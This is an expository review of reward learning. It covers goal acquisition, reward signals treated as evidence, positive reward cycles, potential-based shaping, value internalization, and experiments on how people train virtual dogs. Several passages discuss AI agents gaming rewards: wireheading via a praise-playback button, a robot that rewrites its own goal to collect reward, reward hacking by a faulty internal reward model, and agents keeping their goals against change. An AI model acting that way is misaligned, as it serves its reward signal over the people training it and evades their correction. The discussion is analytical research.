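A goal-based account has to explain where goals come from. De Font-Reaulx argues that this leads to a regress. Acquiring a new ultimate goal looks like a kind of learning, and learning needs a target, but an ultimate goal was supposed to supply that target. Juechems and Summerfield recognize that their own theory is circular if people choose goals for their reward and reward is progress toward a goal. They suggest that simple needs may give rise to more complex goals, and that people pick up goals from friends and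 advertising, but they admit that they don't know how the brain does this. Under Gershman's rule, the agent is attracted by expected prediction error but doesn't choose to be, so that attraction still needs explaining.

Rigoli describes two ways of acquiring ends that don't seem to need a prior target. One is imitation, in which a learner adopts an end that someone else is pursuing. The other is association, as in a 2005 experiment by Parkinson and colleagues. Rats learned that a cue came before sugar water, and the experimenters then paired the sugar with a chemical that made the rats ill. Afterward the rats still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become an end in itself.

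The result shows that the rats weren't working for the sugar. But a temporal-difference learner would behave in much the same way for a while, because it keeps its old value for the cue until it has encountered the cue without sugar enough times. If that explains the result, the pressing should fade with further testing, but if the rats had come to value the cue for its own sake, it should go on attracting them. Either way, the process begins with innate rewards, so we still have to explain what set those rewards.

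Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, answer it with a criterion outside the agent. They take an agent $A$, a set $\mathcal{R}_A$ of reward functions it could have, a distribution over environments $\mathcal{E}$, and a fitness function $F$ that scores whole lives. Each candidate reward function drives the agent's learning in an environment $E$ drawn from the distribution, and this produces a history $h$. The optimal reward function is the one whose histories have the highest average fitness:

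$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim \mathcal{E}}\big[F(h)\big], \qquad h = \text{the life of } A \text{ in } E \text{ under } r_A.$$

Singh and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained a point of fitness for each step on which it wasn't hungry, and none for drinking, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. Many of these, all of which penalized thirst, produced fitter agents than any reward based on fitness alone. The best gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. Agents whose rewards penalized thirst too heavily drank often and ate too little.

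In another version, closed boxes contained food only in the second half of each agent's life. The best reward function rewarded opening boxes from the start, so the agents spent the first half opening empty boxes and could feed themselves as soon as food appeared.

This stops the regress, because the agent needs no goal of reproducing. It has its rewards because agents with those rewards did well. For creatures that depend on one another, approval could be rewarding in the way water is in the grid, even though it adds nothing to fitness directly. This is a conjecture, since Singh and colleagues didn't simulate praise. The definition also doesn't favor innate rewards over goals, because it lets reward depend on anything in the agent's state. Evolution could have selected a rule for choosing goals, or for caring about the opinions of admired people, as easily as a thirst penalty. This account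 explains why people might have such a rule, but not why one of them wants to climb a particular mountain.

### Reward signals as evidence

De Font-Reaulx proposes treating the agent's evidence and its goal as separate quantities. On this view, which de Font-Reaulx calls evidentialism, a reward signal is evidence about a hidden quantity, basic value, which the agent is trying to get. De Font-Reaulx compares this to vision. Light from a tree produces a signal in the retina, and the brain uses that signal to update its estimate of how far away the tree is.

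Formally, an unknown parameter $\theta$ fixes the basic value $u_\theta(s,a,s')$ of each step. (It is unrelated to the setpoints above.) The agent never observes $\theta$. After each step it receives an observation $o_{t+1}$ and updates its belief $b_t(\theta)$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(\theta) \propto P(o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \theta)\, b_t(\theta)$$

The agent then evaluates each situation by averaging over the possible values of $\theta$, weighted by its belief in each. If its model is right and the evidence isn't systematically misleading, its belief converges to the true parameter $\theta^*$.

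Few people think that mice do this calculation. De Font-Reaulx therefore shows that ordinary temporal-difference learning can also work, with the observation $o_{t+1}$ in place of the reward $r$. It is enough that the signal be right on average for every step:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,o_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}\,] = u_{\theta^*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Suppose a step has a basic value of 1, and a moody trainer scores it 3 half the time and −1 the other half. The scores average 1, so after many repetitions the learner ends up with the same value as if the trainer had always given 1. This requires the usual technical conditions, including a separate table entry for each situation and repeated visits to all of them. De Font-Reaulx states the result for the best possible policy, but the update rule above only finds the value of whatever policy the agent is following, so the agent also has to improve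 that policy as it learns.

More experience does not correct a signal that is wrong on average. De Font-Reaulx's example is an agent whose basic value is healthy eating and whose signal is sugar. If salad has a basic value of 2 and cake −1, but sweetness gives salad a score of 1 and cake 3, the learner will settle on 3 for cake. Eating more cake will only make that estimate more precise. A trainer who says "good" to be kind, whatever the learner has done, creates the same problem.

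An agent that reasons about its evidence can revise what it wants. Someone who wants a donut, for example, may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories. De Font-Reaulx argues that such an agent also has no reason to wirehead, since a signal it has manufactured is like an optical illusion whose cause it knows. If the robot with the recording faces the same odds as the robot in the corridor, a real "good" raises the probability that its step was right from 50 to 90 percent. The recording plays "good" whether the step was right or wrong, so hearing it leaves the probability at 50 percent.

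But only the version of the agent that uses Bayes' rule has this protection. A temporal-difference learner that feeds every "good" into its update cannot take into account where the sound came from. Once it finds the playback button, the signal is no longer right on average, and the learner will learn to press the button. If brains learn from reward mostly by temporal differences, people need some further ability to correct for misleading signals. The donut example suggests that they have this ability, but that it is imperfect.

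De Font-Reaulx, commenting online as paul dfr, also concludes that an agent that doubts its signal should hesitate before doing anything irreversible, because later evidence might show that it was wrong about what is valuable. An agent whose signal is its goal has no such doubt, so it lacks this reason to hesitate.

The weakest part of this account is the hidden quantity. De Font-Reaulx denies any commitment to objective values and defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that drives motivation. Someone called Kurt could organize his life around holiness, and psychologists could explain his behavior, even if nothing is holy. That may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the convergence results, which assume a true $\theta^*$ that the signal can represent accurately or inaccurately. If nothing makes Kurt's estimates of holiness accurate, no signal can mislead him about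 it. This problem is easy to miss in the sugar example because everyone already agrees that health is the standard.

A robot learning from a person doesn't face this difficulty, because the hidden quantity can be what the person wants. De Font-Reaulx cites a related idea, assistance games, in which a machine tries to satisfy a human reward function that it can't observe directly.

### Whether the dispute is only about notation

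A critic could say that all of these agents are ordinary reward maximizers under different descriptions. The mathematics supports this up to a point. As with the charging robot and the courier, putting the goal into the state turns Gershman's goal-dependent reward into a fixed one:

$$\tilde{s} = (s, g), \qquad \tilde{R}(s, g) = R_g(s)$$

The same approach works for evidentialism if the agent's belief replaces the goal. The fixed reward is then the basic value the agent expects from a step, given that belief.

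Juechems and Summerfield resist treating everything that affects reward as part of the agent's environment. They accept that hunger can count as part of it, but a hamburger is also worth less to someone nervous before an exam, or to a committed vegetarian, and they find it hard to see moods and moral attitudes as external. This objection fails against the mathematics, because the convention requires only that the learner can't change these things at will. Singh and colleagues already divide the environment into external and internal parts, and put the machinery that computes reward inside the organism. The field's habit of modeling environments rather than agents, which Abel and colleagues call the environment spotlight, may help explain why so few people object to calling these internal states "environment".

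People can change their goals, though, at least to some extent, and the same notation can describe agents that treat such changes differently. A robot is at the dock with a parcel to deliver five steps away. Its task ends when it reaches its goal, the reward is 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, so delivering the parcel returns $0.9^4$, or 0.66. The robot can also take an action that changes its goal to "be at the dock." A robot that maximizes the fixed reward $\tilde{R}$ will take that action, because it gets 1 immediately. A robot that judges every option by its current goal will deliver the parcel, since switching is worth 0 by that standard. A robot whose goal only its operator can change will also deliver it, though all three robots have the same table of rewards. If the first robot works beside someone who says "good" all day, it has an incentive to make hearing praise its goal.

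Byrnes describes a similar contrast between people and the agents that many AI safety researchers expect. Such an agent, if it has foresight and wants to cure cancer, will also want to keep that goal until cancer is cured. People often think it normal for their goals to change over the years, which Byrnes attributes to Approval Reward, since their friends may admire open-mindedness.

The other practical difference is whether the agent may discount a signal. Suppose a person says "good" three times after the same step. If each "good" is a reward of 1, the robot has collected 3, and a fourth will be worth as much as the first. If the words are evidence, the robot is already about 99.9 percent sure that the step was right, and a fourth "good" would barely change its belief. Rewriting the model with a fixed reward doesn't remove this difference, because the person's word still changes the robot's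 belief and is never added to the total that the robot maximizes.

Byrnes and de Font-Reaulx argued over this point in the comments on *Reward Function Design*. Byrnes defines a reward function as whatever occupies that slot in the algorithm. He cares about what the code will do rather than how anyone interprets it, and he asked for an example of an algorithm on each side. De Font-Reaulx offered standard temporal-difference learning for one side and, for the other, an agent that maximizes a hidden quantity but sees only a noisy reading of it. That seems a fair answer, and the recording shows that the two programs can behave differently.

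A robot that can discount a signal may also ignore corrections it needs. If it believes that its trainer, when tired in the evening, says "bad" as often after right steps as after wrong ones, it will learn nothing from the trainer's evening criticism, even if it has misjudged the trainer. A robot that takes every "bad" as a punishment would at least change its behavior.

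## Why an agent that maximizes praise learns the wrong behavior

A robot that treats "good" as a reward and "bad" as a punishment will respond to all of its trainer's feedback, but not always as the trainer intended. In *Social is special*, Ho and colleagues describe two ways this goes wrong. The robot can keep collecting praise without finishing the task, and it unlearns the task once the praise stops. Both can happen even when the trainer is attentive and the praise is sincere.

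### A positive reward cycle

Suppose the robot is at A, two steps from its dock. One step forward takes it to B, and another takes it to the dock, which ends the task. The trainer says "good" (+1) after each forward step and nothing (0) when the robot steps back. There are no other rewards, and the discount factor is 0.9.

A robot that goes straight to the dock gets a return of

$$1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9.$$

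A robot that steps forward to B, back to A, forward again and so on forever hears praise on every other step:

$$1 + 0 + 0.9^2 + 0 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5.26.$$

Shuttling is worth nearly three times as much as going to the dock, because reaching the dock ends the praise. Such a loop of actions, which returns to its start with a net gain in reward, is called a positive reward cycle. A reward maximizer repeats it.

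In the best-known case, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle toward a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point (quoted from their 1998 report in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). People who train virtual dogs make the same mistake, nearly always rewarding them in ways that create cycles.

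A very short-sighted robot would go to the dock instead of shuttling. With a discount factor of 0.5, going to the dock returns 1.5 and shuttling only 1.33, but shuttling returns more once the factor exceeds about 0.62. Ho and colleagues cite work by Knox and Stone suggesting that people can successfully train reward maximizers only if the agents maximize immediate rewards and ignore later ones. But such a robot has little reason to cross a stretch of corridor where nobody is praising it, even to reach something it needs.

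### Breaking the cycle with criticism

The trainer could also say "bad" when the robot steps back. To find out how much this has to cost, compare the robot's options at B. Going to the dock brings 1. Stepping back brings a penalty $p$, followed by the trip from A to the dock, which is worth 1.9 but starts one step later:

$$-p + 0.9 \times 1.9 = 1.71 - p.$$

The robot prefers the dock if $p$ is greater than 0.71. With a penalty of 0.8, for example, endless shuttling returns 1.47, which is less than 1.9.

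A bigger reward at the dock also works, but how big it must be depends heavily on how far ahead the robot looks. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for the final step must exceed 4.74. With a discount factor of 0.99, it must be nearly 50, while the penalty for stepping back only has to rise to 0.97.

The penalty also has to be reliable. A trainer who deducts a full point but misses one backward step in three deducts only 0.67 on average, and the cycle is again the more rewarding choice. The robot may also be able to return to A without stepping straight back. If a side room connects B to A, it can go forward to B, into the side room and back to A, hearing "good" on every third step. That loop returns 3.69, well above 1.9, and the trainer may not think of entering the side room as a retreat.

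Larger spaces need many more penalties. A floor of five by five squares has 40 pairs of neighboring squares. If the dock is in one corner, each pair allows one move toward the dock and one away from it. A trainer who praises every move toward the dock has to be ready to criticize 38 moves away from it. The other two start at the dock, where the task is already over. Ho and colleagues point out that a learner trying to infer the trainer's rewards will explore all the available actions, so the trainer has to watch for all of them.

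The robot also has to connect each "bad" with the right step. Early learning theorists found that animals repeated useless movements that happened to come before food. Similarly, if criticism comes late, the robot could connect it with the step after the one it was meant for.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general way to add guidance without creating profitable cycles. The trainer gives every situation $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, known as its potential, and rewards each move by the change in score:

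$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The robot receives this on top of the task's own reward. Along a route that visits $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The terms between the first and last cancel, because the robot gains the discounted potential of each situation when it arrives and loses the same amount when it leaves. If the task ends in a situation with a potential of 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. If the task never ends, $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to 0 if the potentials are bounded, which again leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$. The extra rewards therefore add up to the same total for every policy from the same starting point, so they can't change which policy is best.

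In the corridor, let the potential be 0 at A, 1 at B and 0 at the dock, and let the task itself give a reward of 10 for docking. The robot then receives the following:

| Move | Shaping reward | Task reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | +0.9 | 0 | +0.9 |
| B to A | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| B to dock | −1 | 10 | +9 |

A round trip from A brings 0.9 and then a discounted loss of 0.9, so the agent gains nothing by shuttling back and forth. Going straight to the dock returns $0.9 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9$, the same as without shaping. Going through the side room doesn't help either, whatever potential the trainer gives that room.

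Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the rewards, any other added reward that depends on the move may lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the task. The penalty of 0.8 was enough in the corridor only because the designer knew its layout.

This requires the trainer to score every situation the robot might reach, criticize each retreat by the right amount, and know the robot's discount factor. In the table, the trainer even has to subtract a point when the robot docks, to take back the credit it got for reaching B. Ho and colleagues note that a computer program can deliver such feedback over a whole environment, but that working it out during a live interaction is severely demanding for a person.

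Trainers also change their standards. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes an extension that lets potentials change during training, as long as the trainer uses the same potential when the robot leaves a situation as when it arrived. If a trainer uses a potential of 1 when the robot arrives at B but loses interest and uses only 0.5 when it leaves, the robot gains 0.45 on the round trip.

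Klassen points out that the optimal value of each situation would make an ideal potential. That value is 9 at A, two steps from a reward of 10, and 10 at B. The step from A to B then earns $0.9 \times 10 - 9 = 0$, docking earns a total of $10 - 10 = 0$, and stepping back from B to A earns $0.9 \times 9 - 10 = -1.9$. A trainer who scores moves this way already knows the best route and never praises anything, so the robot learns from criticism alone. Each score is the advantage of a move compared with the best policy.

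Potential-based praise also can't give the robot a new goal. Without the 10 for docking, every policy starting from A would return the same amount, so the robot would have no reason to prefer the dock to the corridor. The review also reports a result by Wiewiora for simple learners that keep a table of values. Under common rules for choosing actions, giving such a learner potential-based rewards has the same effect on its behavior as using the potentials as its initial value estimates, so the praise acts as a hint about how promising each situation is.

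### When the teacher leaves

Even if a trainer avoids every cycle, the robot can unlearn the behavior once the praise stops, a decline psychologists call extinction. Suppose each forward step costs the robot 0.1 in battery charge, and the robot looks only one step ahead. With praise worth 1, it has learned to value the step at 0.9. If its learning rate is 0.2, each unpraised step moves that estimate a fifth of the way toward −0.1, and after 11 steps the robot prefers standing still. The decline is just as fast after ten thousand praised steps as after a hundred, because the estimate starts at 0.9 in both cases.

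This can happen even when the trainer stays. Ho and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Isbell and colleagues, which found that people frequently stop giving feedback once a learner succeeds. The trainer may be silent because everything is going well, but the praise maximizer treats the silence as a loss of reward and begins to unlearn the successful behavior.

The effect of criticism can last longer than the effect of praise. Ho and colleagues ask why Betsy, whose father scolds her for jumping on the bed, doesn't start jumping once he leaves. A learner that knows the scolding depends on his presence would. But one that has simply learned to avoid the bed can't discover that the punishment has stopped until it jumps again, which it may not do for a long time. Praise differs because the robot finds out whether a praised step still earns praise every time it moves forward.

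### Reward feedback, value feedback and what changes

Ho and colleagues propose that people avoid these problems because they treat feedback from others differently from rewards such as food.

A learner can treat praise as something to collect (*reward feedback*) or as a message about the value of an action (*value feedback*). With value feedback, the learner adopts the teacher's estimate of that value.

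The other distinction concerns what the feedback changes. In a *value update*, the learner revises its estimate of where actions lead, but what it finds rewarding stays the same. In a *reward update*, something becomes rewarding that wasn't before. For the daughter whose father praises her for sharing her toys, the framework allows for three outcomes:

| How she takes the praise | What changes | After her father stops praising |
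|---|---|---|
| As reward | Her estimate of how much praise sharing brings | The estimate falls and she stops sharing |
| As a message about value | Her estimate of what else sharing leads to | She goes on sharing, at least until her own experience contradicts him |
| As a message about value, from which she infers what he finds rewarding | What she finds rewarding | She shares for its own sake |

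Value feedback solves both of the robot's problems, because neither repeated praise nor silence changes the value assigned to an action. MacGlashan and colleagues likewise conclude that trainers' feedback is better interpreted as a comment on behavior, and several learning algorithms now treat it that way.

Value feedback also lets a learner draw conclusions about actions that nobody has commented on. In another of Ho and colleagues' examples, a mother punishes her toddler for climbing onto a chair. From there he could reach the kitchen counter, where there is a shiny object that she knows is a butcher's knife. If he understands that the chair is bad because of what he can reach from it, he can infer that climbing onto the counter and playing with the object are bad too. A child who only associates punishment with whatever is nearby might as easily become wary of the refrigerator.

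This inference depends on what the toddler was trying to do. His mother objected to him climbing the chair because he was using it to reach the knife. If he had climbed up to look out of the window, the same scolding could mean that the chair was unsteady, and he would learn nothing about the knife. He has to work out what she thought he was trying to do.

### Where the learner's own goals come in

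A learner's existing goals play different roles in the two kinds of update. With a value update, feedback is advice about how to get something the learner already wants. If a father praises sharing because it wins friends, and his daughter wants friends, his praise saves her a long period of trial and error. If she doesn't care about friendship, she may share for a while, but sharing won't bring her anything she wants, and Ho and colleagues expect the value she places on it to fade eventually. Potential-based shaping has the same limit, since it can guide a robot to a dock that it already has a reason to reach but can't give it that reason.

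A reward update changes the goals themselves, which removes this test. Once she enjoys sharing, failing to make new friends no longer counts against it. This makes the lesson last and may lead her to look for new ways to share, but she could also keep sharing where it does her no good.

It is harder to explain why any learner would accept such a change in its rewards, because a value update would do just as well by the standard of its present rewards. Goal-based accounts of reward run into this same regress, and Ho and colleagues also look to natural selection to resolve it. A child who sees that the healthiest adults around her enjoy avocados may do better if she comes to enjoy them too, even though her present tastes give her no reason to. Other people may also trust her more if they believe she shares because she likes to, not for some further benefit. Evolution might have favored the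 ability to change rewards for these reasons, and the child need not know them.

The framework leaves out the case in which a learner treats praise as a reward and still acquires a new goal. If Rigoli is right that rats can come to value a food cue for its own sake, the daughter could come to value sharing in the same way, because praise kept following it, even if she understood no message in the praise. She could also have learned the goal by imitation. So her sharing years later wouldn't show how she interpreted her father's praise.

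Ho and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which Cooke and colleagues rewarded children for eating a vegetable they disliked. One month and three months after the rewards ended, these children still ate more of it than children who had only tasted it repeatedly. This is good evidence that a reward's effect can outlast the reward. But stickers and praise both had lasting effects, and the children may have come to like the taste by association. The home studies by Kochanska and colleagues are more informative. Children who received mild, sparse feedback tended to internalize the rule, while children who needed constant rewards and punishments did not. A pure reward maximizer should do best with plentiful rewards. But these studies were observational, so the explanation may instead be that mothers give less feedback to children who already cooperate.

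Ho and colleagues find further support in how rarely other animals train one another. Animals learn readily from food and pain, so if reward feedback were enough for teaching, parents should often use it on their young. But well-documented cases of animals teaching by reward or punishment are scarce. Adult meerkats instead give their pups disabled scorpions to practice on. In one 12-week study, macaque mothers puckered their lips to encourage their infants to walk, but the encouraged infants walked significantly more in only one week. Ho and colleagues admit that such teaching may be hard to detect. Animals may also have less to gain from teaching, however much their young could learn from it.

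### A learner that replaces its caregiver

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) added a reward update to a reinforcement learner. While a caregiver is present, the agent uses the caregiver's social rewards to train an internal social reward model. When the caregiver leaves, the agent keeps learning from rewards that this model generates.

The agent performed navigation tasks in a five-by-five grid. Without an internal model, its performance collapsed when the caregiver left, as expected from the withdrawal problem. An agent with a well-trained model kept the behavior and also coped with a five-block version of the task that went beyond its training. In another environment with multiple agents, the learner internalized prosocial behavior.

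An ordinary reward maximizer can therefore keep working after its teacher leaves by learning to reproduce the teacher's rewards, much as a person with Byrnes's Approval Reward can imagine an absent mentor's approval. However, reproducing the rewards does not prevent cycles. In the corridor with the dock, a perfect internal copy of the trainer would give +1 for each step forward and 0 for each step back, so the robot would keep shuttling back and forth after the trainer left.

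When the internal model had too little training, the agent also went into loops that the model rewarded. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score highly without doing what the score was meant to measure. Further feedback can correct such errors while the caregiver is present, but afterward the agent has only the faulty model to go by.

They also predict, but did not test, that a learner could mistake a means for the goal. If a caregiver praises the agent for moving a boulder on the way to its destination, its internal model may attach the reward to moving boulders, and the agent would then look for boulders even where none were in its way. The daughter who shares for the sake of sharing could be making a similar mistake if her father cared only about her friendships. To move boulders only when they are in its way, the agent has to infer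 the caregiver's goal, and it can copy the caregiver's rewards without doing that.

### Lessons that outlast the teacher

Moving an agent to an environment that rewards different behavior is a harder test than removing its teacher. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study agents that choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. Their learner counts how often each choice has earned a reward in each situation, and chooses in roughly those proportions. People first reward it partly for good conduct, and then it trains in an environment that rewards only task completion.

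Suppose such a learner starts with a count of 1 for each choice and then sees conduct rewarded 80 times in some situation. It takes 80 task-only rewards to bring the two counts level, or 800 if conduct was rewarded 800 times. The effect of training therefore lasts in proportion to the amount of training, whereas the robot gave up after 11 unpraised steps however long it had been trained. The robot's fixed learning rate gives it a short memory, and Brennan and colleagues find that limited memory weakens the protection. Even a learner with a full memory starts breaking the rule long before the counts are level. After 80 rewards for conduct and 20 for the task, the counts are 81 and 21, and the learner breaks the rule about one time in five.

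*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) stores the lesson as a veto on actions instead of as a reward. The title refers to Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her child. In a small simulated world, a "mother" network teaches a "child" network to judge whether an action is acceptable for the person it affects, such as someone asking for water. After the mother leaves, the child pursues its own rewards but can take only the actions it judges acceptable, and those rewards can't alter the judgment.

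A penalty would be less secure than the veto, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. In the corridor, doubling the praise to 2 raises the penalty needed from 0.71 to 1.42. Balogh shows that a fixed penalty is enough only if there is a limit to how much the child can value its own options. Networks with the veto and protected updates caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes, even when further training changed their internal representations.

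The mother plays a smaller role than the name suggests. Balogh defined in advance what counts as harm, so the child doesn't have to work out what she cares about from her reactions. The guarantees cover only worlds that fit a fixed description of the possible situations, and Balogh has no general result on whether the child would keep the veto if it could remove it.

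## Experiments on how people give praise and criticism

Researchers can learn a good deal about what teachers mean by praise by watching them teach. If a teacher expects learners to collect praise, she has to give it sparingly along the way, because otherwise they will go back and repeat steps to earn it again. A teacher who says "good" to mean "that was right" doesn't need to hold back for this reason.

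### Training a virtual dog

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, had people train virtual dogs to walk into a house without trampling the garden. The yard is a three-by-three grid of tiles, with the dog in the bottom left corner and the house in the top right. The correct route follows a path up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden.

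The experiment compared two models of what a teacher expects from the dog. In the incentive model, the teacher expects the dog to treat feedback as reward, and so has to give feedback in a way that ensures the correct route earns the most reward. In the communication model, the teacher expects the dog to treat feedback as information about which actions are correct.

Either kind of teacher might give the dog a biscuit for going into the house, but they should respond differently to a six-step loop. The dog walks up, up and right along the path, then down twice through the garden and left to where it started. A teacher who comments on each action will praise the steps along the path and scold the dog for entering the garden. If the praise outweighs the scolding, the loop is a positive reward cycle, which a teacher who thinks in incentives should prevent by praising less along the path or punishing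 more.

Ho, Littman and colleagues recruited 39 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw 24 differently colored dogs make one move each, which covered every possible move in the yard. Participants responded to each move using a slider from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (+0.5) to a few treats (+1). Feedback around the loop totaled +1.20 on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.61.

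A teacher might believe that dogs live in the moment and so would not be drawn to the loop. To check this, the researchers asked whether a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises, or nothing at all, and 35 of the 39 participants thought it would choose the scoldings and praises. Ho and colleagues reanalyzed the data in 2019, using each person's own answers to such questions to work out which loops that person should have expected a dog to like. By that standard, 36 of the 39 had created at least one profitable loop. These results reasonably answer the objection, although a person could think a dog would enjoy a series of scoldings and praises without thinking it would plan a six-step walk to get them.

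Shocks and biscuits look like incentives, while scolding and praise look like messages, so putting them all on one slider could have made the result harder to interpret. The 2019 article therefore included a version with 80 people. Half could use only a shock, a tap, a rub or a biscuit, and the other half could use only scolding and praise, each at two strengths. With the physical scale, 36 of 40 people gave feedback that contained profitable loops, compared with 35 of 40 with the verbal scale.

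In the 2015 analysis, only one of the 39 people gave feedback in the pattern the incentive model predicts. The communication model did better but did not describe everyone. When Ho and colleagues grouped people with similar feedback in 2019, 15 of the 39 fell into a group that rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded nearly any step onto a path tile, even when the dog was walking away from the house. Most of them had understood the task, since only five failed to mention the house when asked beforehand what they were supposed to teach.

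A dog that took those 16 people's praise to mean "that was the correct move" would learn to wander up and down the path. Ho and colleagues suggest that these teachers wanted to teach "stay on the path" first, or assumed that the dog would group tiles by type. The teachers may well have been communicating about places rather than actions. The study used the two models to predict patterns of feedback but did not fit either to individual teachers, so it is stronger evidence against the incentive model than for this particular version of the communication model.

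### Teachers whose praise is exploited

Teachers can create a loop that earns an agent net reward even when they are thinking about incentives. The engineers who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal knew they were programming a reward maximizer, but the cyclist still rode in circles. It matters more whether teachers fix the problem when they see it.

Ho and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 180 people each. Participants trained a single learner for ten "game days," each of which ended after ten steps or when the learner reached the house. Unlike the dogs in the earlier experiment, this one learned from the feedback as it arrived. Each participant's learner ran one of six programs. Two programs treated feedback as evidence of which policy the teacher had in mind. The other four treated it as reward to maximize. Of these, two planned ahead using a map of the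 yard (model-based learning), and two learned by trial and error which steps earned reward (model-free learning).

All six programs learned to stay on the path, but the reward maximizers often turned back before reaching the house to collect more praise. A day counted as successful if the learner got home in fewer than seven steps. Teachers had more success with the programs that interpreted feedback as a message. In a logistic regression, the coefficient for this contrast was 0.35 in the first experiment, 1.71 in a version where the dogs never moved at random, and 0.40 in a version where the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex. Each coefficient is about four standard errors from zero. In Alex's version, a bathroom replaced the house, a white carpet replaced the garden, and people could only scold or praise.

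Ho and colleagues found no sign that teachers responded by giving reward maximizers less praise for correct steps along the path than they gave other learners. In the first experiment, teachers even gave model-based maximizers slightly more praise than model-free ones, though the model-based ones were better at exploiting it. Programs that were better at maximizing praise were also harder to train.

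The task was not too hard. In simulations with 1,000 artificial teachers for each program, a simple incentive scheme eventually taught all six. It gave a large reward for entering the house from the path, and moderate punishments for entering the garden or walking backward. The scheme also worked for the programs that treated feedback as a message, so teachers could have used it safely without knowing what kind of learner they had, but hardly anyone seems to have found it.

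Ho and colleagues conclude that people persist in using feedback as communication even when it fails. But some of them may have thought in terms of incentives and misdiagnosed the problem. A dog that turns back at the door looks much like one that hasn't understood, and it makes sense to praise a confused pupil more clearly for the right steps. Ten short days on a nine-tile grid may also have been too little time to discover the real cause. Real dogs and children get tired, have wishes of their own and can complain, whereas only feedback drove these learners. For a machine that has to learn from ordinary people, though, it hardly matters which explanation is right, because the feedback contains the same loopholes.

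### The same step after different histories

Teachers change their feedback as a learner improves. In another of the dog experiments, 37 people trained one dog for eight days. The researchers had programmed the dog to improve regardless of the feedback. It walked the correct route on days six and seven, then the six-step loop on day eight. No participant rated it as completely unresponsive. Feedback for correct steps along the path fell by about 0.03 a day but was still 0.65 on the last day, between praise and treats. People gave the loop as a whole +0.67, compared with the +1.20 that people had given to unfamiliar dogs, and 24 of the 37 gave it a positive total.

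With 41 new participants and seven perfect days instead of two, the loop earned only +0.19, which was not distinguishable from zero. This weakens the case against incentives a little, because a teacher weaning a dog off treats would also taper them. However, correct steps along the way still earned 0.43 on average, and a teacher worried about loops could have given this one a clearly negative total.

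Trainers' fatigue could also explain the tapering. MacGlashan and colleagues designed their experiment to rule this out by looking for a change of sign, from praise to criticism. Fatigue might make someone praise a dog less, but it shouldn't make them scold a dog for something they would otherwise have praised.

Their participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green tiles. Before starting, they learned that their dog was already "bad," "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw an example of each level. A bad dog walked straight over the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them by a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each dog then walked the course three times. It behaved as described in the first two rounds, but in the third, every dog took the detour. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 to 50, and the researchers compared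 their ratings of the first step of the third round.

Suppose that the first step of the bad route is worth 2, the first step of the detour 5, and the first step of the good route 8. As with the robot that turned into the side passage, the advantage of starting the detour depends on the learner's habits:

$$\text{for a dog that is usually bad:}\quad A = 5 - 2 = +3,$$

$$\text{for a dog that is usually good:}\quad A = 5 - 8 = -3.$$

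The ratings changed sign too, as no fixed score could:

| Dog's earlier behavior | Advantage in the example | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (improving) | +3 | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright (steady) | 0 | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (getting worse) | −3 | −10.8 | −18 |

The standard deviations were between 20 and 25 points, so the 28-point gap between the improving and steady dogs is about 1.2 standard deviations, a large effect. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report the number of participants. A rough calculation from the means, standard deviations and test statistics suggests 15 to 20 people in each group, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

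The advantage doesn't explain the table's row for the steady dog. That dog is doing as well as usual, so its step has an advantage of 0, but people rated it clearly below zero. They were also no harsher on the dog that got worse than on the steady one. Perhaps they expected their training to have had some effect by the third round and counted a lack of progress as a failure, or perhaps they were annoyed to see the same detour again. Either way, they seem to have compared the step with a standard higher than the dog's current habits.

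In the eight-day experiment, people's feedback differed from the advantage in the opposite direction. Once a dog always takes the correct route, each correct step has an advantage of 0, so a trainer who rewarded only improvement would stop giving praise. People kept praising the dog even after a week without a mistake. Together, the two experiments rule out a fixed score but support the advantage only as an approximation, because trainers reward improvement but also seem to reward correctness.

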